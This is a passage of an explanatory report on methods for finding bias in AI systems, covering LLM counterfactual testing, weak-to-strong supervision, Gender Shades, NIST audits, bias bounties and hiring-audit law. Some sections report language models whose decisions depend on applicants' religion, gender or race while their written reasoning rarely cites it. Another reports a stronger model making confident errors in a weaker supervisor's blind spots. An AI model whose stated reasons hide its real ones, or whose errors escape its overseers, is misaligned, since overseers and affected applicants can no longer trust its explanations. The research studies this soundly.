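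1. A language model reads 30 of the applications, without the tested model's decisions, and proposes factors that might matter. For each one it writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it.
2. The program uses these instructions to make two versions of each application. Another language model rejects factors whose two versions also differ in other ways.
3. The tested model decides on both versions, and the program counts the pairs in which the decision changes.
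4. The program drops any factor that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of those pairs.

Step 3 uses McNemar's test. If n₊ is the number of applications accepted only in the version with the factor, and n₋ the number accepted only in the version without it, the statistic is

(n₊ − n₋)² / (n₊ + n₋)

which is large when most of the changes go the same way. The program applies the Bonferroni correction for the number of factors tested.

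Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a single added sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion rather than a majority one. The net difference was about 93 applications in 2,500. The reported p-value, 9 × 10⁻⁷, implies that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against it. No single pair could have revealed this bias, since more than a third of the changes went the other way. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions, so its written reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

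The main findings were:

| Task | Favoured applicants | Models | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | People with names or other details suggesting they are Black | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | People proficient in English | 3 of 7 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | People who write formally | 2 of 7 | 3.3–4.4 |
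| Admissions | Women | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Racial minorities | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |

An earlier study by Karvonen and Marks had already found the gender and race effects by hand, using the same hiring applications, but the language effects were new. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned biases because it discussed applicants' demographics openly. In admissions, it had none by this definition, although its decisions still depended on some of the same factors.

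Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method's accuracy by giving one model 40 secret biases and 40 that it was told to state openly. The method found 34 of the secret biases, got the direction right each time, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones, for an overall accuracy of 92.5%. Real biases may be weaker than these planted ones. The smaller effects in the table deserve some caution because the 95% confidence intervals included zero for a third of the biases the method reported.

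The team uses "bias" to mean any systematic effect, fair or unfair. A lender might defend a preference for formal writing more easily than one for a religion, and people still have to judge which effects are fair. The method also can't test a factor that nobody proposes. The direction of a result may depend on the applications used. For example, all the hiring decisions were for a software engineering job, so the preference for women might not extend to other occupations.

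The omitted reasons may also be a problem for BiasScope, because it relies on the judge's explanations of its mistakes. If those explanations leave out the real cause, the teacher may never identify it. The later test on fresh comparisons can only reject biases the teacher wrongly proposed, so it wouldn't find the missing cause.

### When the supervisor is the weaker model

Labels can also come from another model. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from labels given by a weaker one, as a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for the stronger model's confident errors in the weaker model's blind spots, meaning examples on which the weaker model is unsure.

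Each example contained two responses, one of which people had preferred. The team measured a model's confidence in the preferred response by taking the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token and converting it to a number between 0 and 1. They called an error a blind-spot error if the strong model's confidence was below 0.25 and the weak model's was between 0.25 and 0.75. The table shows the share of the strong model's errors that were blind-spot errors on two datasets of human preferences. "Imitation" means training on preferred responses, and "reinforcement" means training with rewards learned from preferences.

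| Weak model's training | Strong model's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Imitation | Reinforcement | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement | Imitation | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 45.7% | 7.3% |

The share was higher with a reinforcement-trained strong model in all four comparisons, but eight settings with one family of models are too few to establish a general rule. Osooli and colleagues also found that blind-spot errors were more common when the strong model's confidence varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.93. They suggest using this variation as an early warning. But part of the correlation follows from how blind-spot errors are defined. Where the share was 0.2%, the standard deviation of the confidence was about 0.12, so few scores could fall below 0.25. Where the share was 45.7%, the standard deviation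 was about 0.30.

The paper calls these errors "deception", but the metric doesn't measure intent. It also doesn't show that the strong model does worse in the blind spots than elsewhere, because it leaves out how often the weak model is unsure in general. The errors are still a practical problem, because the team could identify them only by using human labels for the test data. If a developer used the weak model's labels for validation too, many of the strong model's confident errors in the weak model's blind spots would count as correct.

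### Easy questions that models get wrong

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a public test from collected model failures. They started with elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media after new models came out. They expanded these into 500 trial questions and grouped them by the skills involved, which gave 23 basic skills, such as counting objects. This is close to slice discovery, except that people did much of the grouping.

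They then wrote new questions for each skill. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be easy for people, easy to explain and surprising for a strong model to fail. The final test has 544 questions in families of four closely related versions. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

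The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the versions in a family. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

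The entry condition was weak evidence of a systematic failure. With five models making four tries each, at least one of the 20 tries would fail 46% of the time even if each had a 97% chance of success. The repeated tries and related versions can distinguish an occasional error from a consistent weakness. Even then, the test shows which skills are unreliable, not which feature of an image misleads the model.

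### Errors or controlled changes?

Mining errors suits tasks whose answers can be checked with reasonable effort, such as mathematics, factual questions, comparisons with a known winner and code that has to pass tests. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that repair software. A repair counts as correct if it passes all the tests for the reported problem. CASPER forms groups of tasks on which the system behaves similarly, for instance by moving back and forth between editing and testing, and either mostly succeeds or mostly fails. Results within these groups were more consistent than within groups from two standard clustering methods. But a group defined by behaviour may only describe the symptoms of a failure, and a developer still has to find out what the tasks have in common.

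Decisions about people, recommendations and advice usually lack such a check, so testing them requires controlled changes to the input. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the same pairs of inputs could be used with a quality rating or a toxicity score instead of a yes-or-no decision. Controlled changes are also the better method when the answer key may contain the bias, as with the health algorithm that predicted costs.

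For tasks with checkable answers, a developer can use a model's errors to identify a possible bias, then write new questions to test for it. GPT-5's two geography errors suggest that it treats cold places as northern, but two errors can't establish this. The developer could write 200 questions about pairs of cities with similar differences in latitude, half with the colder city further north and half with it further south. If the model fails mostly on the second half, that supports the suspected bias. If it fails equally often on both halves, it is probably just bad at geography.

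## How does self-diagnosis compare with an external bias audit?

Most of the methods described so far need many labelled examples and some access to the model. The developer usually has both, and outsiders often have neither. An external audit therefore starts from the people who might be harmed. It typically has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses the groups to compare and the harm to measure, such as wrong answers or rejected job applications.
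2. The auditor builds or obtains data with enough members of every group, and labels it.
3. The auditor runs the system on these data, often through the same interface that customers pay for, and compares the groups.
4. The auditor publishes the results, sometimes after giving the company time to respond.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

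The researchers checked two existing face datasets and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. They therefore built their own dataset from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliaments with many women, in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". The table shows the error rates from 2017.

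| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines the error rate as one minus the precision, but the figures fit the share of each group that the service misclassified. For Microsoft and IBM, the four group rates weighted by group size add up to the overall rate.)

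The photographs from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which could have caused the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose 437 photographs were consistent and included both lighter and darker people. Microsoft's service made no errors there on men or lighter women, but misclassified 23.8% of the darker women. Skin colour may still not be the direct cause. The researchers suggest it may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. The audit shows who is affected, but finding the feature that misleads the model would take further tests.

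A developer could have found the problem with darker women by studying the service's errors, but only if the dataset included enough of them. Microsoft's service made about 80 errors on the balanced dataset, about 56 of them on darker women. In IJB-A, one of the two older datasets, only 4.4% of the 500 people were darker women. At the same error rates, the service would have been almost 98% accurate on that set, with about 11 errors. About five of those would have been on darker women, too few for most developers to see a pattern.

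A high confidence threshold could have made errors on darker women even harder to find. Only IBM's service returned confidence scores, which ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker women and were close to 1 for lighter people. The service made the most errors on darker women and gave them the lowest scores, so a search limited to errors with confidence above 0.9 would probably have missed some of those errors.

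### Did the companies improve?

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names removed, and named the companies publicly in February 2018. All three had released new versions by the end of June. Researchers repeated the test that August and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

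| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

Overall error also fell at all three companies in the original audit, so the improvement did not come from making the services less accurate for other people. Publicly naming the companies seems to have worked, although there are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos to show whether they improved more slowly. The three companies may also have tuned their services to faces like those in the audit. The dataset was not public at the time, but the paper contained enough information to rebuild it.

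IBM rebuilt its service and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker women, but the August test found 16.97%. The main known difference is that IBM counted only answers given with more than 99% confidence, which left out many of the photographs on which the service did badly. Developers can use a confidence threshold to look for a model's worst errors, but using the same threshold in a published accuracy figure can make a bias look five times smaller.

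### Government tests of face recognition

Gender classification is a narrow task, and a company can fix its gender classifier without fixing its other products. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms, which compare two photographs and give them a similarity score. A score above a threshold counts as a match. A false match, the equivalent of a high-confidence error, occurs when the matched photographs show different people.

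NIST's *FRTE Demographics* (tables dated March 2025) compares how much algorithms' error rates vary by age, sex and region of birth. To measure false matches, NIST pairs photographs of different people who share all three characteristics. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 of these pairs match overall, then compares the groups' false match rates. One of its measures is the highest group rate divided by the lowest.

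The two types of error have different causes. Failures to match two photographs of the same person depend heavily on image quality, which suffers when, for example, the lighting is too dim for dark skin or nobody has adjusted the camera for a very tall person. The rate of false matches varies between groups even with excellent photographs, because some algorithms give systematically higher scores to pairs from certain groups. This can happen when the training data includes too few people from a group.

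A small shift in scores can produce a large difference in false match rates. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, and the threshold lies four standard deviations above the average for one group. About 3 in 100,000 pairs from that group will falsely match. If another group's average is half a standard deviation higher, about 23 in 100,000 will. If a system searches 10,000 photographs of people from the same group by making 10,000 separate comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is about 26% for the first group and 90% for the second. NIST warns that some search systems work differently and need their own tests.

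In a large 2019 study, NIST found differences in accuracy between demographic groups in most of the face recognition algorithms it tested. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. The best current algorithms may do much better, but a police force or shop may not be using one of them.

### How the two approaches differ

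| | Self-diagnosis | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the groups? | Usually nobody, since they emerge from the errors | The auditor or the law, usually beforehand |
| Where do the data and labels come from? | The developer's validation set | The auditor's own collection, or records from the company |
| What access does it need? | Answers and often confidence scores or internal layers | Often only the system's answers |
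| Can unexpected groups emerge? | Yes, if the errors form a pattern that someone interprets correctly | Rarely, unless many people search freely |
| Which harms count? | Answers that disagree with the labels | Anything the auditor can measure, including rejections and wrongful stops |
| Who may suppress the result? | The developer | A company that pays for the audit or controls access |

The main advantage of self-diagnosis is that nobody has to think of the right group beforehand. Gender Shades could compare only the groups its labels recorded. Its dataset included no children and no members of parliaments in Asia or the Americas, so it would have missed a failure on any of these groups. Adding characteristics also requires many more photographs. NIST's five regions, five age groups and two sexes already make 50 combinations, and each needs enough photographs for a reliable comparison.

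The main advantage of an external auditor is independence from the developer's data and labels, which can hide a bias, as they did with the health-risk algorithm. An auditor who collects new data can avoid this. Auditors have blind spots too, and a badly chosen dataset can make a biased system look fair, but other people can repeat or challenge a published audit.

Outsiders can also look at harms that no validation set records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches by March 2026. Police held one woman, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A developer who studied the algorithm's errors might have found what caused the false match, but not why the police trusted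 it.

Few studies apply both approaches to the same system. The multiaccuracy experiment comes close, because it used the balanced set of faces that auditors had built for Gender Shades. On those faces, a second model found that the researchers' own classifier made errors on dark-skinned women, a group the audit had already identified. The experiment therefore supports combining the two approaches more than choosing one.

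Twitter's image-cropping tool is another partial example. After users complained of racial bias in 2020, the company ran its own analysis of the tool and partly withdrew it, then in 2021 offered prizes to outsiders who found further harms. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, report that the organisers highlighted entries on biases other than race and gender. This was not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the entrants could start from Twitter's analysis and the organisers asked them to go beyond it, and because Twitter's own study did not search through validation errors.

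### Paying outsiders to search

Twitter's contest was the first known bias bounty, modelled on the rewards that software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Kucenko and colleagues found five such programmes up to November 2024, all in the United States, and Twitter was the only company that had run one on its own AI tool. Total prizes ranged from $7,000 at Twitter to $24,000 at the US Department of Defense.

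The Department of Defense asked people to look for bias in a language model through a chat window, with no coding required. The winner found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men. A standard list of groups could easily omit pregnant women, so this is a good example of a participant finding an unexpected group using only the chat window, without the model's validation data.

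Twitter's judges scored each entry by hand. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose a way to do this automatically. A participant submits two programs:

- g, which decides whether an input belongs to a group
- h, a model that does better than the existing one on that group

Requiring a better model separates a fixable failure from a hard case. Blurred photographs may have a high error rate, but if nobody can submit a model that does better on them, there is nothing to reward. The organiser then tests the submission on held-out data that participants can't see. If μ is the group's share of the data and Δ is the reduction in its error rate, the value of the submission is

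μ × Δ

which is exactly the amount by which overall error falls if the organiser uses h for the group and the old model for everyone else. The organiser accepts submissions whose value is high enough and pays in proportion to it. Because overall error can't fall below zero, there is a limit to how many submissions the organiser can accept and how much they cost.

Groups can overlap, so a fix for young people could undo an earlier fix for women. After each change, the framework checks whether an earlier version of the model did better on any previously accepted group. If so, it uses the earlier version for members of that group. These repairs were common in the experiments on US census data.

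Testing many submissions on the same held-out data creates another problem, since some will succeed by luck and participants can learn from each verdict. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that the verdicts remain reliable if the number of held-out examples is at least

65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³

where U is the number of submissions, δ is the acceptable probability of failure and ε is the smallest value the test must not miss. The number of submissions hardly matters, because a million need only about 65% more data than a thousand. Precision matters enormously. With 1,000 submissions and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 690,000 examples to catch every fix worth 10 percentage points of overall error, and about 690 million for those worth one point. This is a worst-case bound, and the census experiments used between roughly 4,400 and 39,000 held-out records. A real bounty would probably work with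 far less data than the proof requires, but without its guarantee.

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified version on 83 students in 36 teams. The table shows some of the 15 changes that one of the most successful teams made.

| Round | Group | Share of data | Group error before | Group error after | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | – | 27.96% |
| 1 | Men | 52.4% | 28.7% | 17.3% | 22.03% |
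| 2 | Women | 47.6% | 27.2% | 16.6% | 16.98% |
| 4 | People over 30 working unpaid in a family business | 0.2% | 22.6% | 14.5% | 16.94% |
| 15 | Cases picked out by a classifier trained on the model's errors | 0.1% | 56.0% | 32.0% | 16.68% |

The first two rounds replaced the model for everybody, so their large gains mostly reflect a poor starting model. The other 13 rounds together lowered overall error by only 0.3 points. Some of those small gains may be luck, because the students could see the results on the held-out data and the trial left out the protections against overfitting. In the last round, the team looked for a pattern in the model's errors, as this approach recommends. It found a group with an error rate of 56%, but the group was hard to describe. Across the class, teams that combined their own ideas with automatic searches did better than teams that relied on algorithms alone.

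The framework can't find every bias. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that nobody can demonstrate a failure on a group if the data contain no representative members of it. A bounty run this way therefore has the same limitation as the developer's validation set. Payment by μ × Δ also favours large groups. If a group is 0.1% of the data, halving its error rate from 60% to 30% earns only as much as reducing everyone's error rate by 0.03 percentage points. Kucenko and colleagues describe a similar objection to Twitter's scoring, which gave more points for harms that affected more people and so discouraged entrants from studying small groups such as transgender people.

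### What access would auditors need?

An auditor with only ordinary customer access can still search for unnamed groups. For example, an auditor could have run Domino on the Gender Shades photographs for all three services, because Domino doesn't need the model's confidence scores or internal layers. The main obstacle is a shortage of data, since most clustering methods need more than a few dozen errors.

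Searching for high-confidence errors also requires confidence scores, which neither Microsoft nor Face++ provided. Some of the other methods need the model's internal layers or gradients. An auditor would need the training data, or at least counts from it, to check whether a failure comes from a shortcut or a shortage of examples. The outside team that found the bias in the health-risk algorithm also needed patients' medical records.

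Companies may refuse auditors access for reasons such as privacy, security and trade secrets. Supervised access at the company, or an interface that returns embeddings and confidences without releasing the model, would address some of these concerns. An audit that breaks a service's terms of use can also expose the auditor to legal action, and one conducted under a non-disclosure agreement may never reach the public. Kucenko and colleagues add that commercial platforms that run bounties depend on the companies as customers, so they have a reason to suppress findings. Twitter let entrants to its bounty publish after a set period, and other programmes could easily do the same.

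### What the law requires

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls its Local Law 144 the first in the world to mandate published bias audits of commercial algorithms. As DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* explains, an employer that uses such a tool needs a new audit by an independent auditor every year, has to publish the results and must tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares selection rates by race and sex:

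impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

This measure doesn't involve errors at all. In the following invented example, a tool has a perfect impact ratio of 1 but makes four times as many mistakes about women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 40 | 40 |
| Applicants the tool selects | 40 | 40 |
| Qualified applicants among those selected | 36 | 24 |
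| Wrong decisions | 8 | 32 |

A search through the tool's errors could find this problem if the employer knew who was qualified. The impact ratio needs no record of who was qualified, so it can reveal unequal treatment even when the past decisions used as labels were biased. However, it does not cover groups outside the law's categories, such as disabled or older applicants.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. *Null Compliance* found published audits for only 18 of 391 employers, but could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, and three quarters of the test calls made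 to report a problem went to the wrong place. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city found one problem at 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about.

Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* predicted that the agency would be more aggressive in its enforcement under its new commissioner, with more money and staff. That prediction is about the agency's work in general, so it is only indirect evidence that employers will face more checks on their hiring tools.

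The European Union's AI Act relies more on self-diagnosis. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and their data must sufficiently represent the people the system will be used on. If other data isn't enough to find and correct bias, they may process sensitive information such as ethnicity under strict safeguards. Developers need such records to compare error rates between ethnic groups.

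The Act lets providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, so the 2026 date in older guides may be out of date.
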